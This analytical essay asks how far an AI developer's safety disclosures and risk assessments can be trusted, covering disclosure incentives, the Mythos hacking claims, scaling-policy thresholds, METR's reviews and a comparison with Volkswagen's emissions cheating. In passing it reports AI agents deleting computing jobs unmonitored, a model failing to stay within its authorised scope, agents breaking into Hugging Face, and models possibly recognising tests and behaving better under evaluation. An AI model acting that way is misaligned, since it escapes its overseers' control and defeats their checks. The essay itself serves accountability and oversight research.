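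A developer can often soften its account of a danger without hiding anything, an option that the choice between admission and concealment leaves out. Suppose a frank account would destroy 20% of a brand's value, while a softened one would destroy 10% at once and another 30% if readers saw through it. Softening then does less expected damage if the chance of readers seeing through it is below one in three. A company would be most tempted to soften its account when its audience had little time or expertise to question the interpretation. That may be why the most favourable version went to Congress, though a hurried reply by staff who knew less about the incidents would look much the same. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei later accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better.

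Despite the company's admissions, Casar called its reply insufficient on 2 September because it withheld the logs and did not fully answer most of the questions, including how often models used inside Anthropic had acted outside their permitted environments in the past year. He also observed that nobody outside the company could test its claim that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents.

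Casar then asked whether Anthropic would hold back training runs or releases until METR had finished an independent review. Disclosure can lead to pressure for delay even when the fault is in the past. Anthropic had already paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. A company watching this exchange might conclude that admissions only invite more demands. But much of Casar's anger was about missing answers, so a fuller admission might have done Anthropic less harm.

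### The gap in the biological safeguards

On 14 August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters that nobody had been asking about. The gap lasted until April 2026, so it was still open when the company published its first Risk Report in February. That report did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

The Next Web mentions no outsider who noticed the missing filters. That April, however, an outside tip led Anthropic to a separate fault, on the same platforms, that had let a few contractors use models without permission. The missing filters left no victims to notify and little evidence for outsiders to find. If the chance of exposure was below 25%, a company with the incentives in the example would have kept quiet.

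Anthropic included several damaging details. It wrote that many of the vendors supplying contractors lacked the screening to stop even less sophisticated attackers, and that before April such an attacker could probably have been hired. But it said the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That reassurance relied on another self-assessment. Anthropic used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the contractors' messages, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Most of these came from Anthropic staff or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. They would probably have missed any harmful conversation that Sonnet 5 didn't flag.

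The disclosure is better evidence of candour than the July one, because outsiders had done much less to force it. Anthropic said it published such failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps, as a company with a sincere mission might. It may also have expected forgiveness, at least from specialists. Mowshowitz thought somewhat better of the company after reading about its mistakes, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst of them.

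The admission also has less flattering explanations. Hundreds of employees could read the full Risk Report, so a leak may have been more likely than it looked from outside. A company can also reduce the damage from an admission by publishing it where few people will read it. This one appeared in a 186-page document, and most journalists led with the change in the misalignment rating.

A developer can also choose when to disclose problems. Anthropic disclosed the July breaches within a week of finding them, but disclosed the missing filters in its next scheduled Risk Report, about four months after the gap closed. Until then, outsiders had no reason to doubt a February estimate that turned out to be too low.

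Mowshowitz's condition about omissions is hard for any reader to check, because successful concealment leaves no public record. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review the draft Risk Report against internal documents and published the resulting criticisms. One was that a section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and another was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was unusually informative about alignment. Publishing those criticisms was candid, but readers still don't know what happened in the incident, or whether Anthropic withheld it because describing it would be dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

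Gaps in Anthropic's monitoring also limit what it can admit. According to a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had checked only about 0.2% of the kind of internal traffic in which the cybersecurity incidents occurred. The same review describes an unmonitored AI agent that deleted many computing jobs. Staff learned of the agent only because the jobs had disappeared.

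The developer could fix most of the faults it disclosed that summer without giving up a product. Its earlier admission that the Mythos models were dangerous came closer to requiring that sacrifice, because it delayed their general release, though the delay may also have advertised their power.

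## Whether a safety brand rewards overstating danger

A developer might benefit from calling its own model dangerous, because the warning could make the model seem formidable. If so, its warnings would need as much scrutiny as its reassurances. People tend to believe an admission because it goes against the speaker's interest, and that reason does not apply when the speaker benefits from the admission.

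### How a warning could pay

A warning that a model is good at hacking can also advertise it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the company did not train the model specifically to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Customers want those improvements, so the warning could make the model more appealing to them, unlike a warning that a model disobeys its users.

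Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks Anthropic uses alarm in this way. When the company put a similar model on general sale two months later, Marcus described its method in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "Scare, hype, release. And repeat." He pointed out that its valuation had jumped after the April warning. He also recalled that in 2019 OpenAI had at first withheld its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous. Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped write that announcement, and Marcus thought they had been running "literally the same play for seven years". The jump in valuation is weak evidence for his view, because Anthropic's revenue was also growing very quickly.

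Alarm could also lead to rules that burden rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's own advantage. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Reid Hoffman, an investor whose firm owns part of Anthropic, defended the company as "one of the good guys" (Fortune, 2025).

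Sacks's accusation fits California's SB 53 poorly, because that law mainly binds large developers like Anthropic and not startups, but it fits restrictions on access somewhat better. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argued that limiting access to Mythos, whether through Anthropic's guardrails or government export controls, concentrates control of AI among a few companies. Anthropic also used the model's abilities to argue for a policy it already favoured. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's announcement of the limited release, cited them as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. However, a policy can benefit a company without being a scheme, and Anthropic may simply believe its argument.

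A safety company would have little purpose if AI turned out to be safe. Researchers who fear AI may also prefer to work for a company that takes the danger seriously. Those researchers might interpret an ambiguous result as dangerous even if they weren't thinking about publicity, just as a team that wants to release a model might interpret the same result as a pass.

### What false alarms do to credibility

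The invented population from earlier has 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. If 30% of the dangerous models pass, the developer correctly reports the other 70 as dangerous. If it also reports 5% of the 900 safe models as dangerous, it adds 45 false alarms. It then reports 115 models as dangerous, of which 61% actually are.

Now suppose that the developer benefits from raising alarms and reports 20% of the safe models as dangerous. It raises 180 false alarms, and the chance that an alarm is true falls to 28%. The developer still catches 70 dangerous models, so anyone who counted only those would notice no decline. Because fewer safe models pass, the chance that a model that passed is dangerous also rises slightly, from 3.4% to 4%.

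A developer can also exaggerate a real danger, which is closer to what most critics of the Mythos announcement had in mind.

### What outsiders confirmed about Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. The company said the model had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

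Readers could not check most of this, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". For some flaws they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed since April. This stops the company from inventing evidence later, but outsiders can't judge how serious a flaw is until the document is published.

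Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, including a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises that no model could solve before April 2025.

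The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Marcus had made a similar objection to Anthropic's own demonstration in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, complaining that the company had turned off sandboxing, which isolates a program so that a flaw in it does less damage. His objection doesn't apply to all of Anthropic's evidence, because Carlini and colleagues also described an attack that combined four flaws to escape the sandboxes of both a browser and an operating system.

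An independent body confirmed that the model was unusually good at hacking, at least on weakly defended networks, but not that this ability was unique. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, the gap between 6 and 3 could easily be luck. If two equally able models finished nine times between them, a gap at least that large would occur about 37% of the time. However, the later Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, so it was probably still ahead.

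According to Fortune (2026), the security firm AISLE found that smaller, free, openly available models could also detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. But AISLE gave those models the code sections containing the flaws, while Mythos Preview had to search for them. Detecting a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. In Anthropic's own test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

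Anthropic overstated how severe many of the flaws were. In April, its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and the company extrapolated from those reports to thousands of severe flaws. Its May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), covered 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical.

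About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers. Of the flaws both had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also counted more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). He suspected that the model was rating severity without expert instructions, which would make the discrepancy an error rather than a deception. Anthropic had published the ledger he used to find it. Even so, the error made the April announcement more impressive.

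Some security experts were unimpressed. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of Mythos Preview's five reports about curl, only one was a real vulnerability. Posting as bagder, he concluded in *#Mythos finds a #curl vulnerability* that the hype "was primarily marketing". Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic asked people to trust data it would not release. His objection about secrecy is stronger than his claim about ability, since Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of the browser with Opus 4.6.

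### Whether the danger called for the delay

Whether a developer should withhold a model with confirmed hacking ability depends on how much harm a general release would have done, and nobody observed one. Marcus wrote in June that "the world has not ended", but only a limited group had been using the model. If a precaution works, the warning can look like a false alarm. But a company that profits from alarm can also excuse a false warning by claiming that its precaution worked.

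The extra time helped defenders somewhat. Mozilla made repairs, and Anthropic said its partners had found more than ten thousand severe flaws in their software and other important systems by 22 May. But volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they had patched only 75 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked the company to slow down. The independent developer Willison thought the risks were credible and extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

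GPT-5.5's result suggests that Anthropic could not have kept such abilities from the public for long by withholding its own model. The company itself predicted that many developers would soon have similar models, and gave this as a reason for defenders to start early.

The end of the delay is harder to explain. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release. Eighteen days later, it released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for general use, at double the price of its Opus models. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the safeguards passed risky questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic may have finished work on the safeguards that was already well advanced in May, or its May statement may have been too pessimistic. People soon found ways around the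 safeguards, which suggests that the company was too confident in June rather than too alarmed in April.

### What warnings have cost Anthropic

Amodei responds to the charge of hype by saying that caution has been expensive, and he cited the Mythos delay among the company's sacrifices. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. After that, participants had to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The delay still postponed sales to everyone else, but the publicity may have helped recover some of those sales, and outsiders can't calculate whether the company gained or lost overall.

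The political drawbacks are clearer. Sacks's attack followed a post by Clark, and Amodei wrote that opponents had "attacked intensely" his call for government power to block model releases. The worst conflict began in February 2026, when Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nolan reported that the Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

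Anthropic was already in conflict with the government over its limits on military use, though not over its warnings, when it announced Mythos Preview. A business that only wanted attention could have found a less risky way to get it than telling that government its product threatened national security.

Anthropic's warnings to investors are weaker evidence of sincerity, because securities law gives any company a reason to list its risks in full. It wrote in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which few companies would say about what they sell, but the warnings did not stop the shares from opening well above the offer price.

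### Whether the two biases cancel

A developer with reasons both to hide danger and to exaggerate it might seem likely to end up near the truth. In the invented population, it doesn't:

| Dangerous models that pass | Safe models reported as dangerous | Chance that an alarm is true | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 61% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 20% | 28% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 5% | 47% | 6.6% |
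| 60% | 20% | 18% | 7.7% |

With both biases, each kind of report is less informative than with either bias alone. A false alarm about a safe model doesn't correct a false pass for a dangerous one, though the total number of alarms can still look right. If 60% of dangerous models passed and the developer raised 75 false alarms, it would report 115 models as dangerous, the same number as in the first row, but only 40 of them would be dangerous.

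The two biases could largely offset each other, but only if they were almost equally strong and affected the same result at the same time. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a developer that wanted its AI model to seem 0.2 safer than it was to increase sales, and 0.15 more dangerous to gain publicity, would have a net bias of only 0.05. Its reports could then be more detailed than if it cared only about sales.

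Anthropic's incentives to overstate and to understate danger mostly apply to different results. It has most to gain from alarm about abilities that also make a model valuable, such as hacking, and from reassurance that the model will behave and its safeguards work. On 7 April it warned that Mythos Preview's hacking skills could have severe consequences. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, described the risk from the model's own misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. Both judgements may have been sincere, but each also suited Anthropic better than the opposite judgement would have.

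The incentive to overstate a danger can also reverse. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, emphasising the model's hacking ability helped to justify the delay and advertise the model. Once the company wanted to sell Fable 5, it needed customers and officials to believe that the same danger was under control. Readers therefore had more reason to doubt both the warning in April and the reassurance in June. There is little reason to suspect hype in an admission that Anthropic's biological weapons filters had been off for eleven months, because such an admission does not help to promote the company or its models.

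## Whether the company's survival depends on its models passing

Admitting that an old filter was off harms a developer much less than failing the model it plans to sell next. Some people doubt that Anthropic could withstand such a failure. The company has promised to act when a test goes badly, which means delaying a model or paying for safeguards. It also owes enormous sums for computing power, which it expects to cover with income from new models. It therefore needs those models to pass, which could bias its assessments, because people often find a way to reach the result they need.

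### How a stricter promise can weaken a test

A developer with no safety policy has less reason to skew its results, because it can admit that its model is dangerous and sell it anyway. A developer that has promised to hold back dangerous models would lose that income, so the promise gives its staff a stronger motive to read an ambiguous score as a pass. The American psychologist Donald Campbell observed more generally in the 1970s that the more people rely on a measure to make decisions, the more pressure there is to distort it.

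Suppose, with invented numbers, that reporting a danger costs a developer $1 billion in bad publicity. Adding safeguards would cost another $2 billion, and holding the model back would cost another $10 billion. A false pass costs it $5 billion on average, once the chance of exposure is taken into account. A developer that cared only about money would then behave as follows:

| What the developer has promised | Cost of reporting the danger | Cheaper choice | What the public gets |
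|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion | Report it | A dangerous model with a warning |
| To add safeguards | $3 billion | Report it | A safer model with a warning |
| To hold the model back | $11 billion | Give a false pass | A dangerous model with no warning |

The strictest promise has the worst outcome here because the developer breaks it in a way that outsiders are unlikely to notice. The same promise would have the best outcome with a developer that meant to keep it, because that developer would never release the dangerous model. If outside testing raised the average cost of a false pass to $12 billion, even the selfish developer would report the danger and withhold the model. A strict promise is therefore most useful when other people can check the result.

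A developer that writes its own rules can also avoid the consequences of a bad test result by changing the rules, so it has no need to shade the result. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it pledged to pause if its models outpaced its safety measures. It was worth $380 billion when it dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. Dropping the pledge makes the company's promises look less reliable, but if the argument about pressure is right, it should also have made the company's test results somewhat more trustworthy, because a bad result no longer threatened to force a pause.

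### What Anthropic can afford

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, when it made its first operating profit, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The Tech Portal reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Most of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months was a non-cash accounting charge that grew because Anthropic's valuation had risen.

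Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it sold 956 million shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and raised another $26 billion privately from business partners. The two sales raised about $105 billion before fees, which gave the company roughly $237 billion, less whatever it had spent since September.

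In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* adds that the company expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount.

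Anthropic could get out of some of its spending commitments. From 2027, it can cancel a lease with SpaceX on 90 days' notice (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). But it has agreed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion "regardless of actual usage", a phrase Mowshowitz reprinted from the prospectus.

Many of the payments are years away, however. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and Anthropic already has more than three times that amount. If it held back a new model for three months and a third of that quarter's revenue went to competitors, it would lose about $5.7 billion, or 2.4% of its reserves.

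Anthropic could also keep selling its older models, which are very profitable to run. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion serving customers and earned $16.3 billion in revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of its computing power went to training, research and its own use of Claude.

Anthropic can survive failing a model, and probably several, but it could not stop improving its models for years and still pay for everything it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimated that the company's five largest computing deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the equipment arrives. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue would be about $68 billion a year. Understanding AI estimates that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off. That is hard to imagine without better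 models than the company has now.

### Losing ground to rivals

A single failed test therefore threatens Anthropic's competitive position rather than its survival, and the company can lose that position much faster than it can become insolvent. Its revenue grew by about 147% between the first and second quarters, but by only 47% between the second and third, when OpenAI had a strong new model and several of Anthropic's models were unpopular.

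Even so, the company grew by nearly half in its disappointing quarter, and in late October Mowshowitz thought Claude Opus 5.5 had already put it back in front. When the lead changes hands every few months, there is little reason to think any single release decides the company's future. People inside the company may worry more. If they believe Anthropic can only improve the industry's standards from the frontier, they would see a few months in second place as a failure of the mission as well as lost sales.

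The share sale has increased the pressure in some ways. SAN predicted in June that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, investors might complain that Anthropic was slow and "too safe". Investors can't outvote the founders, but a falling share price would make raising money more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares. Lenders also prefer steady income, and Amodei told CNBC he hoped the company would earn an investment-grade credit rating and borrow in future, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

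On the other hand, Anthropic warned investors before they bought shares that it might delay training or restrict releases if its safety measures were insufficient, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation* noted, so they can hardly say a delay was unthinkable. The share sale also gave Anthropic enough money to get through a delay, and by the end of the month it had paused general releases of new advanced models.

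### The threshold that the business plan aims to cross

The conflict between the tests and the business is clearest in AI research. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. By his reading, the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. But one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is for automated research, so Anthropic will cross it if the plan succeeds.

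According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic concluded in the middle of its share sale that it had met the policy's threshold. On 2 November it told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, the day it announced a price range for its shares, it wrote in an amended prospectus that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers the expected pace of progress as well as the abilities of any one model.

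A company that desperately needed a pass would probably not have announced the opposite that week. It could have kept its forecasts vague until after the listing, and outsiders would have had trouble disproving them. But METR had just published a review that reached nearly the same conclusion about the company's pace, which made silence more awkward. Securities law also discourages a company from leaving out something so important to its business.

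The admission was also unusual because crossing this threshold suggests that the business plan is working, which is good news for shareholders. Investors later paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range, and the announcement may have helped raise the price.

The immediate burden on Anthropic was also small. Under the RSP, it plans to record critical AI development work, search those records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models, and assess its models' alignment more systematically, but it does not promise to stop the research. Its separate promise to delay "highly capable" models still depends on having a significant lead over competitors.

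Zinner found no announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Five days earlier, co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised that the company would soon publish a report on where it stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But Anthropic first disclosed the decision in a long legal document that mainly investors would read. It didn't say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. It also conceded in its filings that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards, a problem of ability that candour wouldn't solve.

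### What has followed a bad result

The survival argument also depends on the assumption that a failed test means losing the product. In practice, a developer can hold the model back, release it with added safeguards, or change the rule. Anthropic has usually added safeguards, which costs far less than abandoning a model.

The first important case was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. At the time, the RSP required Anthropic to apply AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) precautions to any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or similar weapons. In one trial, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only internet access averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, about 2.5 times as much. In the system card, Anthropic estimated that the risk would remain acceptable for any improvement up to 2.8 times.

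By that standard, Anthropic could have reported a pass. Instead it said it had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It applied ASL-3 as a precaution and released the model the same day. It added filters that read conversations in real time and block dangerous material about weapons. It also tightened security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

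Anthropic resolved an ambiguous result against its own model when a more generous reading was available, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the survival argument. But it had been preparing the safeguards for months, so the decision caused no delay, and it had narrowed the security standard eight days before. Anthropic's researchers had reported a few months earlier that one version of the filters increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A company can tolerate these drawbacks, especially if it can make the filters cheaper to run later.

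Anthropic now treats similar results as routine. Opus 5.5 reached the CB-1 threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic put it on sale with filters. The company can also sell the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is for general use, while Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations the company has vetted, as Observer explained. Fewer people get the riskier version, but the company still earns money from both.

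Anthropic already knows how to sell a model above CB-1, so it has little reason to pretend that one falls below it. Anthropic has judged that Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 all fall short of the higher threshold, CB-2. It has not yet had to work out in practice how to release a model that crosses CB-2, and doing so could require stricter controls or a long delay. The judgements may all be correct, but staff would feel the most pressure to pass a model at this threshold, so readers have more reason to want outside checks on CB-2 than on CB-1.

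### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI has needed successful models at least as much as Anthropic has, and it has built its identity less around safety. Yet in September 2026 it reported in *Path to Astra* that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's RSP. The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

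In August OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. It began releasing the model two days after the announcement. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group access to the model's full abilities. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI reported the danger, added safeguards and sold the model.

Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. A day later, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. OpenAI held the model back even though the fundraising gave it an obvious reason to wait for a better test result or interpret the existing one more favourably.

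Circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to report the failure and withhold the model. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so officials and journalists were already watching for the next failure, and releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been reckless even by commercial standards. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra. By late October Mowshowitz was looking ahead to version 6.2, so the company had given up one version of a product but kept its place in the market. Announcing a Critical hacking ability may also have attracted some customers. Still, OpenAI's decisions show that a developer that badly needs money can report a failure, even without a safety brand.

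### Volkswagen's "clean diesel"

In the late 2000s, Volkswagen began selling diesel cars in the United States as "clean diesel", for people who wanted low fuel consumption without the pollution. To sell them, it had to show that they met strict new American limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 guilty plea that its supervisors had realised in about 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet those limits and attract enough customers.

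Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected the official laboratory test from signs such as how the driver was steering. The car ran its pollution controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road. American regulators said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen cheated despite its clean-diesel brand, and the brand helped to make a passing result indispensable, because nobody would have bought a clean diesel that had failed a pollution test.

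Volkswagen also had a safeguard available. Other manufacturers injected a urea solution into the exhaust to break down the pollutants, but the equipment cost more and drivers had to keep the tank filled. Volkswagen left the equipment out of many cars and used too little of the solution in others. An available safeguard therefore does not guarantee an honest result if it would make the product less attractive.

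An important difference from Anthropic is that Volkswagen promised a clean car, so a truthful bad result would have contradicted its advertising. Anthropic mainly promises to be careful with a dangerous technology, so it can report that a model is dangerous, add safeguards and still appear to be keeping its promise, as it did with Opus 4. Volkswagen also could not change its limits, which were fixed by law, whereas Anthropic can amend its thresholds and has done so.

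Volkswagen's deception was deliberate, but nothing public suggests that Anthropic has rigged a test. A false pass at an AI developer is more likely to come from weak tests or hopeful interpretation. An AI model might also learn to recognise tests and behave better in them without anyone having designed it to, a possibility Volkswagen never faced. The developer could then be deceived along with everyone else.

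Volkswagen's cars were also much easier for outsiders to check. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported on three diesel cars they had tested on ordinary roads. They needed only the cars, some instruments and a modest grant, and did not need Volkswagen's permission. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limits, while a BMW mostly stayed within them. Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year and confessed in September 2015, after the regulators threatened not to approve its next models. The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, yet in 2016 it sold more vehicles than any other carmaker.

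## What outside reviewers found when they checked Anthropic's assessments

Unlike the researchers who exposed Volkswagen, anyone who wants to check Anthropic's risk assessments needs the company's permission, because most of the evidence is in its internal records. METR has reviewed several of these assessments with Anthropic's cooperation. It considered whether each conclusion was right and, separately, whether the evidence was good enough to support it.

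METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But AI companies give it access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The companies could end that access, so METR has some reason to soften its criticism of them. Its published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it has been blunt anyway.

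### Sabotage by Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and that the same would be true of future models within certain limits. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received drafts from Anthropic both with and without redactions, so it could see what the public version left out. METR agreed with the overall risk rating but disputed parts of the argument.

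Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating in a report dated 11 February 2026, and again let METR read the unredacted version. METR (2026) also used the system card, outside research, its own measurements of the model's abilities and early results from tests it had not released. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

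METR's main disagreement was about the alignment assessment. It thought Opus 4.6 might have recognised some of the tests, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. It also knew of some minor bad behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. nostalgebraist had asked what Anthropic would have observed if an earlier model really had been deceptive. METR's findings show that the tests could miss bad behaviour, though not that Opus 4.6 was deceptive.

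METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. The evidence is also weaker against sabotage that a model is trying to hide than against clumsy misbehaviour.

Anthropic revised the report after receiving METR's comments, and METR also reviewed the new version of 3 March. METR advised readers to rely on its review of the original. That was good advice, because the original is closer to Anthropic's reasoning when it released the model. Readers who judged the company only by its corrected reports would overestimate how well it assesses a model without help.

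### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report contained a weaker argument. The company concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, automating research and development in any field. It relied heavily on a survey of 16 of its staff about their use of the model. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used further non-public material that Anthropic shared, along with some that METR had received for an earlier review.

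METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the wording of the questions could have influenced the replies. METR's own research had also shown how inaccurately people answer such questions. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks had taken 19% longer.

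A sample of 16 can establish little. If 17% of Anthropic's researchers thought a model could do their job, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in 20. That minority might also be right, if they were the people who had worked out how to get the most from the model.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. This changed the result by only one person in 16, but it made the model look less capable than the replies justified. A larger problem was that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation. METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it, and that this could be dangerous too.

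If METR had seen only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of what had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including its own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field of research.

Anthropic's conclusion in February was right, but the survey did little to support it. Staff might well have given similar answers about a somewhat more dangerous model, so such evidence cannot lower the false-pass rate by much. METR recommended larger surveys with more precise answers, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

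### What Anthropic reported in August

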